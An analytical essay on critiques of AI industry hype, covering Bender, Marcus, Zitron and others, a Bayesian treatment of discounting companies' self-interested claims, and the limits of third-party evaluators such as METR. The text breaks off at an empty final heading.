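# Is the AI industry driven by hype? The critique of AI developers' claims and competence, tested against the evidence

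## What do critics mean when they say the AI industry runs on hype?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a branch of computer science and, more loosely, the products that come out of it. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most people have used the term for programs that produce text, computer code and pictures on request. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest ones. Investors, banks and the companies themselves have put hundreds of billions of dollars into the work, and some of the companies' leaders have made large promises, including machines that outdo people at every mental task. Critics say that much of this is hype, and that AI companies exaggerate what their products can do, how quickly the products will improve and how much money they will make. Some add that the companies do not know what they are doing.

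The critics do not all mean the same thing, and some disagree with each other about as sharply as they do with the companies. Four terms come up often. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word; developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model with access to software tools. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next step, repeating this until it finishes the task or gets stuck. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models publicly available at a given date, so the frontier models of 2024 no longer count.

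### What counts as hype

In *Anthropomorphism in AI*, the philosopher Adriana Placani (2024) defines hype as the "misrepresentation and over-inflation of AI capabilities and performance". She focuses on people who describe machines as if they were human. In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, said that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". In 2018 a New York Times article praised the chess program AlphaZero for its seeming insight and its romantic style of play. The newspaper was not selling AlphaZero, so hype in this sense does not require a sales motive or a lie.

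Another of Placani's examples fits her argument less well. Health professionals compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 patient questions, and rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against less than 5% of the doctors'. Placani objects that a chatbot cannot empathise, since empathy means sharing someone's feelings. That objection is fair, but the raters also preferred the chatbot's answers and scored them higher for quality, and those findings hold even if "empathetic" is an inflated description.

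Placani's definition covers what a system does now. The debate over AI hype is also about the future and about money, so hype here means any public claim that overstates what a technology does, will do or is worth. Such a claim counts even if the speaker believes it, because an investor who acts on a wrong forecast loses the same money either way.

Five different claims can be hype in this sense. Take a company that sells an agent for writing software. It might claim:

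1. that the agent can fix a certain kind of bug (present capability);
2. that it does so nearly every time, without breaking something else (reliability);
3. that programmers who have it get more done, even after the time they spend checking its work (usefulness);
4. that next year's version will do the programmer's whole job (future progress);
5. that the company is therefore worth a trillion dollars (financial value).

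Any of these can be true while the next one down is false, yet people treat evidence about one as evidence about another. For example, an executive cites an exam score to support a valuation, or a critic cites a falling share price to show that the models don't work. Neither inference holds without several more steps.

### The history behind the charge

The field got its name from a grant application. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College working on what they called artificial intelligence. Their starting conjecture was that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The linguist Emily M. Bender, one of the industry's best-known critics, argues that the phrase was a marketing term from its first use. In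 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she writes that the four men needed a name that would cover a varied set of problems, appeal to a funder, and set their work apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) gives much the same account.

Three years after the application, the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After fifty tries, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it would eventually walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted general-purpose superhuman intelligence within ten years, according to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a Communications of the ACM column on the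 history of AI as a brand.

The American government lost patience and cut funding after the 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation, and the British government did the same after a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Bender notes that both reports described great enthusiasm and poor results. Researchers call such collapses in funding "AI winters". Another followed a brief boom in the 1980s in "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules. As late as the 2010s, IBM lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on Watson, the program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

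The term "artificial intelligence" went out of fashion and came back. Textbook writers of the 1970s and 1980s stopped talking about human-like machines and described the goal as making computers more useful. Researchers who worked on neural networks preferred "machine learning". Around 2020 they began to say "artificial intelligence" again, and the columnist thinks this is because everybody knows artificial intelligence, but not large language models, from films and novels. That is a plausible guess, but the column cites no document in which anyone at a company gives that reason.

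People in this field have more than once promised human-level machines by a certain date and failed to deliver them. That is a good reason to discount claims about future progress, but it gives little reason to doubt claims about present capability, which anyone can check. A funding pitch from 1955 has no bearing on whether a program can find a bug today. The same column, though otherwise scornful, also records that in the 2010s neural networks began to do better than expected in one application after another.

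### A misleading name and the people it serves

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna turned the complaint about the name into a book, *The AI Con*. Their three main premises are that "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, that language models string words together without understanding them, and that the story of intelligent machines benefits the people who tell it.

To support the first premise, Bender lists the kinds of systems sold as AI. Some calculate the shape of a protein, choose chess moves, translate, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces or generate text. Others purport to tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. This last example is her best, because the success of protein-folding systems is no evidence that face-reading software works, but calling both "AI" could lead a police force that buys the software to think it is.

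Bender goes further and writes that all these systems are separate and purpose-built, so the appearance of one thing that can learn flexibly is an illusion. This is true of the protein and chess programs but much less true of language models. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Claude was not built for number theory, and the company's customers use the same general-purpose model to draft letters and write programs.

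The second premise goes back to a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, which used the image of a "stochastic parrot", a system that produces likely sequences of words with no idea what they refer to. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) traces the spread of that image, sometimes without credit, through *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *n+1* and *The New York Review of Books*. Kagan-Kans grants that the view was "maybe" defensible in 2023, when chatbots were more like toys than tools, but thinks the systems have since outgrown it. Bender has not softened her position. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, Bender and Inie (2026) reject even ordinary statements that a chatbot makes mistakes or answers questions, because they say such language hides the limits of what they call "probabilistic automation systems".

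LaCroix and colleagues make a more careful version of this complaint. They coin the word "glosslighting" for using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, so that the audience hears the familiar meaning and the speaker can retreat to the technical one when challenged. "Reasoning" is one of their examples. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models," a much-cited paper, showed that language models can get further with a problem if they first write out intermediate steps. The paper leaves open whether the network is "actually" reasoning, but its title uses the word without that qualification. LaCroix and colleagues do not accuse anyone of deliberate deceit. They are concerned with the foreseeable effect of such language and the rewards for producing it.

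This criticism identifies a real habit, and companies do profit from it. Still, if "reasoning" only means writing out steps that lead to more right answers, the technical claim is modest and may well be true. The word leaves an inflated impression, but to show that the impression is false, a critic has to find tasks on which the model fails and a reasoning person would not. The argument is then about the model's abilities rather than the choice of word.

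A hostile review on Substack, *"The AI Con" Con*, attacks the book's logic. The reviewer argues that hardly any word has a precise definition, and that things can exist without one, as explosions do. The reviewer also argues that describing how a system works doesn't settle what it can do. A brain is also a lot of cells that respond to other cells, and developers now train models by rewarding good answers as well as by text prediction. Both points are sound. The reviewer's objection that it is inconsistent to call AI useless and also say it will replace writers is weaker. An employer can replace a good writer with a bad machine if the machine is cheap and readers have no alternative, and much of what worries Bender and Hanna is of that kind.

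The remaining premise, as roughly summarised in reviews reprinted on the *The AI Con* page of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, is that talk of intelligent machines gives cover to changes that harm workers, widen inequality and damage the environment. Bender and Hanna combine this with the claim that the machines don't work as sold. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, separate the two claims. They define hype as industry-led speculative stories in which AI is transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary, and they decline to ask whether the stories are accurate. In their view, hype is a problem because it helps to "entrench" AI, concentrating money and power in one industry, spreading AI products quickly through every sector and leaving the public no say in the direction. They therefore consider teaching people what AI can really do the wrong remedy,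 and instead recommend contestation, which means undermining the legitimacy of the people who spread hype and building collective power to choose something else.

Under Chowdhary and colleagues' definition, a claim can be both hype and true. This differs greatly from Placani's usage and from what most people understand by the word. It also has a drawback, because someone trying to undermine a speaker's legitimacy will usually want to say that the speaker is wrong, and Chowdhary and colleagues have given up that argument, at least as their main one.

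### A ceiling on the technology

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, has criticised neural networks in public since 1992, and his criticism is about engineering. *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, his December 2024 reply to a journalist, summarises his view. He holds that language models are weak at reasoning about causes, physical objects, other minds and mathematics, and that more data and computing power ("scale") will not fix this. He argues that a new model may get one of his published examples right only because the example was in its training data, and still make the same general kind of error. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches people across the board, but not soon, and only after new ideas. He thinks it would be a "hybrid" system, with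 language models as one of several parts.

The Communications of the ACM column uses the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show with a car behind one of three doors, to illustrate a general kind of error. ChatGPT, in the GPT-4 era, explained the problem clearly and correctly. The columnist then wrote six variations, each changing a word or two so that switching doors no longer helped. ChatGPT recommended switching every time, once to a door already open with a goat behind it. The experiment was a good one, but AI companies have since replaced that generation of models several times.

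By late 2026 Marcus had shifted his emphasis to money. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published on 13 November, argues that training is getting more expensive and that, because every company uses similar methods on similar data, nobody keeps a lead, prices fall and profits stay out of reach. Marcus still calls the models unreliable and bad at following instructions, but the claim that they face a technical ceiling has almost disappeared. He acknowledges the case that the models are improving and answers that they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions, which is a different claim and much easier to defend. He admits to one error, that inflated valuations lasted far longer than he had expected. He also guesses that nobody will be surprised if AI-written code turns out to lie behind a large Microsoft outage, which is speculation that a critic who wants evidence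 from companies should avoid. The Associated Press reported that month that Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

Marcus has never treated weak technology as safe. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026), from October, lists harms ranging from fake pornography and phishing to a wave of computer break-ins that month. In a PBS News interview, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), he called for more than voluntary rules.

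### A business that does not add up

Ed Zitron focuses on the AI industry's finances. He has run a public relations firm and now earns his living mainly from a newsletter and a podcast. By his own count, the newsletter had close to 115,000 subscribers in August 2026. Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, repeats the writer Nick Heer's summary that Zitron has two themes, the economic case for AI and its usefulness, and is zealously opposed to both.

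On the economics, Zitron argues that building and running the models costs far more than customers pay, that the big cloud companies do not disclose how much of their revenue comes from AI, and that investors keep going because they hope for a later payoff that nobody can describe. He blames journalists for much of this. In *Premium: Bursting Bubbles*, from 20 November, Zitron (2026) lists their weaknesses, including a willingness to believe anything with a large number attached and a habit of following consensus. He compares AI to the metaverse, the virtual world for which Facebook changed its name and on which, by his figure, it burned $70 billion. He grants one difference, which is that AI had a product people could try.

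Zitron has become less absolute about the usefulness of language models than his reputation suggests. *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, 2026), published in August, calls them interesting and useful for speeding up small units of work, but too unreliable for anything that matters. His evidence is partly his own experience. One model took half an hour to help him repair his son's *Minecraft* add-on, and another installed a mod but then broke things when he asked for controller support. He reports these experiences honestly, but they are very limited evidence. They don't show what a hospital or a software firm gets out of the same tools, and neither does one delighted customer in a company's advertisement.

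In November he made a more interesting concession, writing that defenders of AI are correct that language models are now a dangerous new tool in the hands of the average cybercriminal. He adds that this does not disprove his thesis that the technology's returns and capabilities "have been and are overstated". Strictly, he is right, since a technology can be powerful and still be oversold, but the concession narrows his thesis to the claims that AI products fall short of what was promised and that the returns are overstated. He has not moved on the second claim. On 1 December, the preamble to Zitron (2026), *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, was still advertising weekly reports on the finances of "the AI bubble". The programmer Dan Luu, who calls him the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen, reviews his predictions in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, starting with one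 from 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company".

### From snake oil to normal technology

*AI Snake Oil*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, has a title similar to Bender and Hanna's but makes a different argument. It mainly criticizes software that supposedly predicts people's futures, such as whether they will commit a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor thought other kinds of AI worked. Their newsletter is now called *AI as Normal Technology*.

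In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan announced a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes advanced AI as a transformative general-purpose technology. The three expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think slow human and organisational change will hold back its effects. They sort opinion by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. In their view, many AI executives take the potential seriously but ignore the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same, since they also picture an all-powerful technology and only want to slow it down. Others see the obstacles clearly and treat existing professions and institutions as things to protect from change. The three place themselves among the few who take both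 the potential and the obstacles seriously.

They still criticize company claims, but on narrower grounds. They argue that models do far better on tasks whose results a computer can check than on open-ended ones, and that forecasts of runaway progress rely on the first kind. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the exercise regularly with newer models, which could show that they are wrong.

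### The quarrel over "fake and sucks"

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton sorted these varied critics into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer. The first, mostly outsiders, held that AI "is fake and sucks". The second, mostly people who build or study the systems, held that it is real and dangerous. Newton placed himself in the second.

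In Newton's account, the first camp, which he associated with Marcus, argues that language models only predict and do not understand, so they cannot become superintelligent. It holds that making them bigger brings smaller and smaller gains, and that these limits are permanent. Silicon Valley will therefore probably never get its money back, and AI will fade as digital collectibles did. Newton countered with ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the technology companies' plan to spend $250 billion on infrastructure in the following year, and a list of things AI had done in 2024, from detecting tuberculosis by the sound of a voice to piecing together fragments of the Epic of Gilgamesh. Critics, in his phrase, stare at the floor of AI's abilities while the builders raise the ceiling. He also borrowed the blogger Scott Alexander's description of how these arguments go. A critic shows that a model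 fails at some simple task and says the task needs real intelligence, a bigger model does the task, and the critic finds another.

The replies came within days. Marcus denied holding the view. He had told Newton by email that AGI would come, and he had never said that language models would vanish. He objected that the list of achievements mixed chatbots with special-purpose systems, when the question was whether chatbots deserved the investment. He also called the two camps a false choice, because a stupid system can be dangerous. One that can't tell fact from falsehood, for example, is very useful to a propagandist.

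The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed with Marcus that the choice was false and supplied a case. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, distinguishes a technology that does harm by working as intended, on a huge scale, from one that does harm because institutions come to depend on it while it still doesn't work. Shotspotter, a system of microphones that was supposed to tell police where someone had fired a gun, started with press coverage that worried about surveillance. Years later an audit found that it was wasting New York officers' time. Reporters had asked whether the thing was desirable before anyone had established that it worked. (Lee Vinsel's name for criticism that accepts the seller's account and adds alarm is "criti-hype".)

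Benjamin Riley, an education writer who considers himself a sceptic, disputed how many sceptics think that AI is fake and sucks. When he asked Newton for names besides Marcus, he got Zitron and one blog. Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* sorts the sceptics into eight groups and puts Marcus in a category of his own. The groups include cognitive scientists who think scale alone will not produce AGI, linguists who use the models in their research, teachers, artists, scholars of technology and power such as Bender, and the Princeton pair. Only one group, where he places Zitron, comes close to thinking that AI is fake and sucks. Edward Ongweso Jr, in *The phony comforts of useful idiots*, objected instead that Newton only gestured at the dangers he professed to take seriously. Read, in *The AI backlash backlash*, later found that a run of columns like Newton's were also vague about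 whom they were criticising.

Newton was wrong about who believes what, and his critics were right. His evidence was also uneven. Heavy use shows that people get something out of a product, but heavy spending won't persuade anyone who thinks hype drives the spending.

The two years since have supported Newton's view on capability. In December 2024 Marcus listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that nobody had come close to solving robustly, which is hard to say now, after the Riemann proof. His point that machines can be stupid but dangerous is also somewhat weaker now. It holds for propaganda, which need not be accurate, but breaking into a computer requires an attack that works. Marcus and Zitron both count hacking among the harms of language models in 2026, and that danger comes from the models' competence.

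Karpf's other argument has held up better because it didn't assume that the models would stop improving. He granted that GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3. Sceptics had underestimated the technology, while its promoters had overestimated it, promising, for instance, that the problem of false answers would soon be solved. Karpf argues that we should be least forgiving of mistaken forecasts by the most powerful people, because a billionaire's forecast raises money and blocks rivals whether or not it comes true.

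### Scepticism that accepts the progress

In November 2026, Dan Williams, a philosopher who writes a newsletter on belief and persuasion, divided the field differently. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) begins with the strongest claims that people in and around the industry make: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will then remake the world within years. Williams calls these claims the "superintelligence perspective". He doubts it, and asks what an honest doubter has to concede.

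He thinks AI systems can do quite a lot. The length of software tasks that models can finish has been doubling every few months. In 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown security holes in common software and produced a computer-checked proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics with a million-dollar prize each. The Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of those problems, did it with Claude's help. Forecasters with proven records had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it happened that July. So his own position, which he calls "responsible AI scepticism", means not calling the models stochastic parrots, not denying abilities that they have or are plainly about to have, and not announcing that the method is about to hit a wall.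 For examples of the claims he rejects, he links to the paper by Bender and her colleagues, an essay by Noam Chomsky and one by Marcus. He lists Narayanan among the responsible sceptics.

The remaining doubts are about speed and scale. Williams argues that extraordinary events are rare and need extraordinary evidence, and the superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest change in human history. But he does not claim that his argument is conclusive, so he insists that sceptics must allow that the other side might be right, and that collective decisions should take this possibility into account. Even if his doubts are sound, the change would still go in the same direction, only more slowly, less evenly and less completely.

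This is a good standard for arguments about AI's capability and progress, and several well-known critics don't meet it. But it doesn't settle the rest of the dispute. Williams remarks that AI executives, unlike the fraudster Elizabeth Holmes, have built their industry on something that verifiably works. Zitron could agree and still argue that the technology costs too much.

### Which premises evidence can test

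Anyone with access to a model can find out whether it can do a task today, and how often it fails, by running it many times. Usefulness is harder to test, because it requires comparing people who have the tool with people who don't. Zitron's premise that the revenue will never cover the costs is also a factual claim. The companies' accounts will settle it, but slowly, and the companies could speed this up by publishing more of them.

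Marcus's claim of a ceiling is testable if he names the task and the date beforehand, as in "No language model will do this by the end of 2027." It is practically impossible to disprove that "there will always be something simple that they get wrong." Executives' predictions of superintelligence are just as hard to disprove when they include no date or definition. Marcus and his opponents also need to agree in advance on what counts as a success for language models, because today's agents are language models that run programs, search files and use proof checkers. Otherwise, when an agent succeeds, a defender will call it a triumph for language models, and Marcus can credit the kind of hybrid system he recommended all along.

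Bender's premises also mix a factual claim with a question of definition. The claim that the systems sold as AI are all purpose-built is factual, and it is false of language models. Whether a program that proves theorems "understands" them depends largely on what the word means, and a higher score will not persuade someone who thinks understanding requires a speaker with something to communicate.

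The premises about power mix facts with judgements. Researchers can measure how much of the world's computing a few firms own, or how fast government offices adopt their products. But people who agree on every fact about the models will still disagree about whether that is too much, how far the public should be able to refuse, and how harshly to judge a rich man's failed forecast. Chowdhary and colleagues are the clearest example, because they say openly that accuracy is not their complaint, so no benchmark result can refute them. The question of who controls AI becomes more urgent if the boldest claims about it are true.

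## How much is a company's claim worth when the company profits from it?

Anyone can test a public chatbot, but outsiders cannot normally inspect a model that a company has yet to release, and much of what the public hears about AI comes from the companies that sell it. Critics often answer such claims by pointing out who profits. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. AI companies gain money, staff and political favour when people think their systems are powerful.
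2. People who gain from a belief tend to promote it, sincerely or not.
3. So a company's claims about its own systems deserve less trust than the same claims from someone with nothing to gain.

The first premise has decent support. *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, cites studies in which investors rewarded "AI washing" (selling a product or company as AI-powered when it uses no AI or the AI does much less than stated). Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe a loop in which funders give capital to companies with high benchmark scores, giving companies a financial reason to chase scores. Academics face similar incentives. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that machine-learning researchers gain resources and influence by describing the social benefits of their methods,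 and that nobody holds them accountable when the benefits don't arrive.

But companies do not always gain from seeming powerful, so self-interest can lead them to understate their models' abilities as well as overstate them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would automate research. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, checked it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had said, but that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Admitting to crossing such a line invites awkward questions, so Anthropic may well have had an interest in understating what its models could do.

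When a company profits from a claim, that is a reason to trust the company less, but it does not show that the claim is false. A drug company, for example, profits from saying that its drug works, and some drugs do work.

### Putting numbers on the discount

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% belief is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

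posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has made a certain breakthrough, and the company then announces it. Suppose the company would make this announcement 90% of the time if the breakthrough were real, and 45% of the time if it were not, because executives get carried away or want to raise money. (These figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 90/45, or 2, so the odds double from 0.25 to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. The announcement is evidence for the breakthrough, but the breakthrough is still probably not real.

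If the evidence were a check instead of the announcement, and a real result would pass it 90% of the time and a false one only 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 90. The odds that the result is real would rise from 0.25 to 22.5, a probability of 96%. A real result is as likely to be announced as to pass the check, so the check is stronger evidence only because a false result is much less likely to pass it than to be announced.

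The argument from incentives is about that second number. At its strongest, it implies that the company would make the announcement just as often without a breakthrough as with one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and belief in the breakthrough stays at 20%. The announcement would lower that belief only if the company were more likely to announce a false breakthrough than a real one, and a profit motive alone doesn't imply that.

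When a company that is eager to boast says nothing, it probably has no breakthrough to announce. If this company would stay silent 10% of the time when it has a real breakthrough and 55% of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 10/55, and its silence lowers belief in a breakthrough from 20% to about 4%.

Repetition adds much less evidence than it seems to. If five executives make the same claim and a listener counts each as separate evidence with a ratio of 2, the listener will end up 89% confident in it. But if all five are repeating one internal memo, the memo is the only evidence, and the listener should still be only about 33% confident.

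The prior also matters, which explains some of the bad temper in the debate. After the announcement, a sceptic who started at 5% should be at about 10%, and an enthusiast who started at 60% should be at 75%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 55 points to about 65. After the hard check they would be at 83% and 99%.

### A ranking of evidence

Evidence is stronger the harder it would be to produce if the claim were false. This gives a rough order, from weakest to strongest:

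1. An executive's remark. It costs almost nothing to make, and if it is vague enough, nobody can ever show that it was wrong.
2. A staged demonstration. The system has to do something in front of an audience, but the company picks the task and the audience does not see the failed attempts.
3. A test that the company runs itself. This produces a number and often a description of the method. The company still chooses the test, the settings and whether to publish.
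4. An outsider's test on the company's terms. Someone else does the measuring, perhaps on unreleased models, but the company has a say in what they see or what they may print.
5. An outsider's test on the outsider's own terms. The company can't pick the tasks or bury the result, though the outsider usually has to make do with the public product.
6. A result that anyone can check, such as a machine-checked proof. Nobody has to trust the speaker. But one such result only shows that the system did this thing once, perhaps with human help, and leaves open how often it fails and at what cost.

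Selective publication does the most damage to company-run tests. A false result passes the check above 1% of the time. If a company runs 20 independent checks of this kind and publishes only a pass, it will have at least one to publish 18% of the time, even if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 90 to about 5.5, and belief in the claim reaches 58% instead of 96%. The published check looks the same in both cases. Dave and colleagues simulated the market for AI tests using a rule that a company's published score can never go down, which they chose to imitate how companies report.

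The order is a rule of thumb, and a careful company study can be better evidence than a sloppy independent one. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes GitHub's controlled studies of its own programming assistant, Copilot, as methodologically rigorous. It still advises readers to take vendor funding into account when weighing findings, and applies the same caution to productivity estimates from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells help with adopting AI.

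Outside evaluators also have limited freedom to work on their own terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Many rigorous audits need more than "black-box" access, where the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. Researchers who probe a model risk losing their access or receiving legal threats. As a result, the evaluators who see the most are usually the ones who have agreed to the company's conditions.

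### Evaluators who need the company's permission

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lower of their four levels, auditors lean heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception. The best practice of early 2026 reached only the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. They also warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. (Some of these authors work for evaluators, METR among them, and evaluators stand to gain from a rule that companies need more evaluating.)

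METR has been unusually open about the compromises behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models. Any participant could leave without METR telling the public, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left. Participants could also redact private information about themselves, and METR noted the redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it says that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement calls. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas they could approve certain reports under earlier arrangements.

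Even on such terms, an evaluator can publish criticism of the company it evaluates. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Such a finding is more credible than praise, because an evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would rarely publish it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible, so that others have to take less on trust. Other scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. They could also tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

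Independent checks are difficult in practice. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Those are sensible reasons, but a company with something embarrassing to hide would give the same ones. METR has the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

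*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that the law make companies pay for evaluations but give them no say in choosing the evaluators. METR relies mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a lot of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models.

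Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is far from enough. Gyges points out that tokens are worth money, and METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, once funded the research centre from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that METR would get the money, but concedes that there is no proof.

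The suspicion that METR simply says what Anthropic wants should carry little weight, because METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against it. The social ties are still a real problem, and so, as Gyges points out, is Anthropic's ability to withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

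Evaluators and safety groups also have an interest that pulls the other way. METR exists to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, so finding nothing to worry about would be awkward for it and might lose it donors. *Key Institutional Considerations* treats political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which evaluators can manage by disclosing them or stepping aside. When METR calls a risk low, it goes against its interest in finding danger but serves its interest in good relations with Anthropic. There is no simple formula for how much to discount such a finding, which is another reason to want the evidence itself.

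### What the senators heard

A company's predictions are especially weak evidence, because a company that will succeed and one that won't can both make them in good faith. They can still be very persuasive. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It identifies three recurring ideas: AI will bring tremendous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must be free to build it so that American values prevail.

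At the first hearing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company was working on tools that might one day help with climate change and curing cancer. He added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal left out Altman's admission and presented his hope as a fact, though nobody had produced evidence for it. The admission was the more credible part of Altman's statement because it did his company no good.

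The largest estimate came from outside the industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told senators that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, more than 200 times the value of the whole US stock market, but did not explain to them how he reached that figure. He had signed an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models, so a wish to sell AI is unlikely to explain the figure.

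Leach is less convincing on where the senators' ideas came from. To show that they took up the industry's belief in inevitability, Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Leach also says the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but the study's own appendix lists only eight of the 21 witnesses as purely industry and three more, including Gary Marcus, as partly so.

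Leach ends with Bender's claim that the technology will never live up to the hype. This is also a forecast, and nothing in the hearings supports it.

### The critics' own stake

Critics also have something to lose. Bender and Hanna are selling *The AI Con*, and Narayanan and Kapoor are selling *AI Snake Oil*. Zitron sells a premium edition of his newsletter, presumably to readers who expect him to criticise the industry's finances. Marcus has criticised neural networks since 1992, and it would be painful to have been wrong for that long. Kou and colleagues describe the discussion of machine learning as hype-driven among both its builders and its critics, "to different degrees".

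Critics can publish selectively, just as companies can. If a model answers 99% of questions correctly, a critic who asks it 500 questions has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one failure to post online. The critic would find one with a terrible model too, so a screenshot of one failure is almost no evidence of which kind of model produced it. To show that a model is unreliable, a critic also has to report how many questions it answered correctly.

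By the same reasoning, critics are most informative when they make claims that weaken their own case. Zitron's concession that language models are now a dangerous tool for ordinary cybercriminals is better evidence than another of his complaints about them.

The companies, though, have far more money at stake than their critics, and they hold test results they can choose not to release. A critic who works from public products and company accounts has much less to hide, and can print the exact questions so that others can repeat the test. The Communications of the ACM columnist who altered the Monty Hall puzzle was plainly hostile to the industry, but any reader who suspected unfairness could at the time type similar puzzles into ChatGPT and check the answers.

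## Which claims by AI companies were false or misleading?

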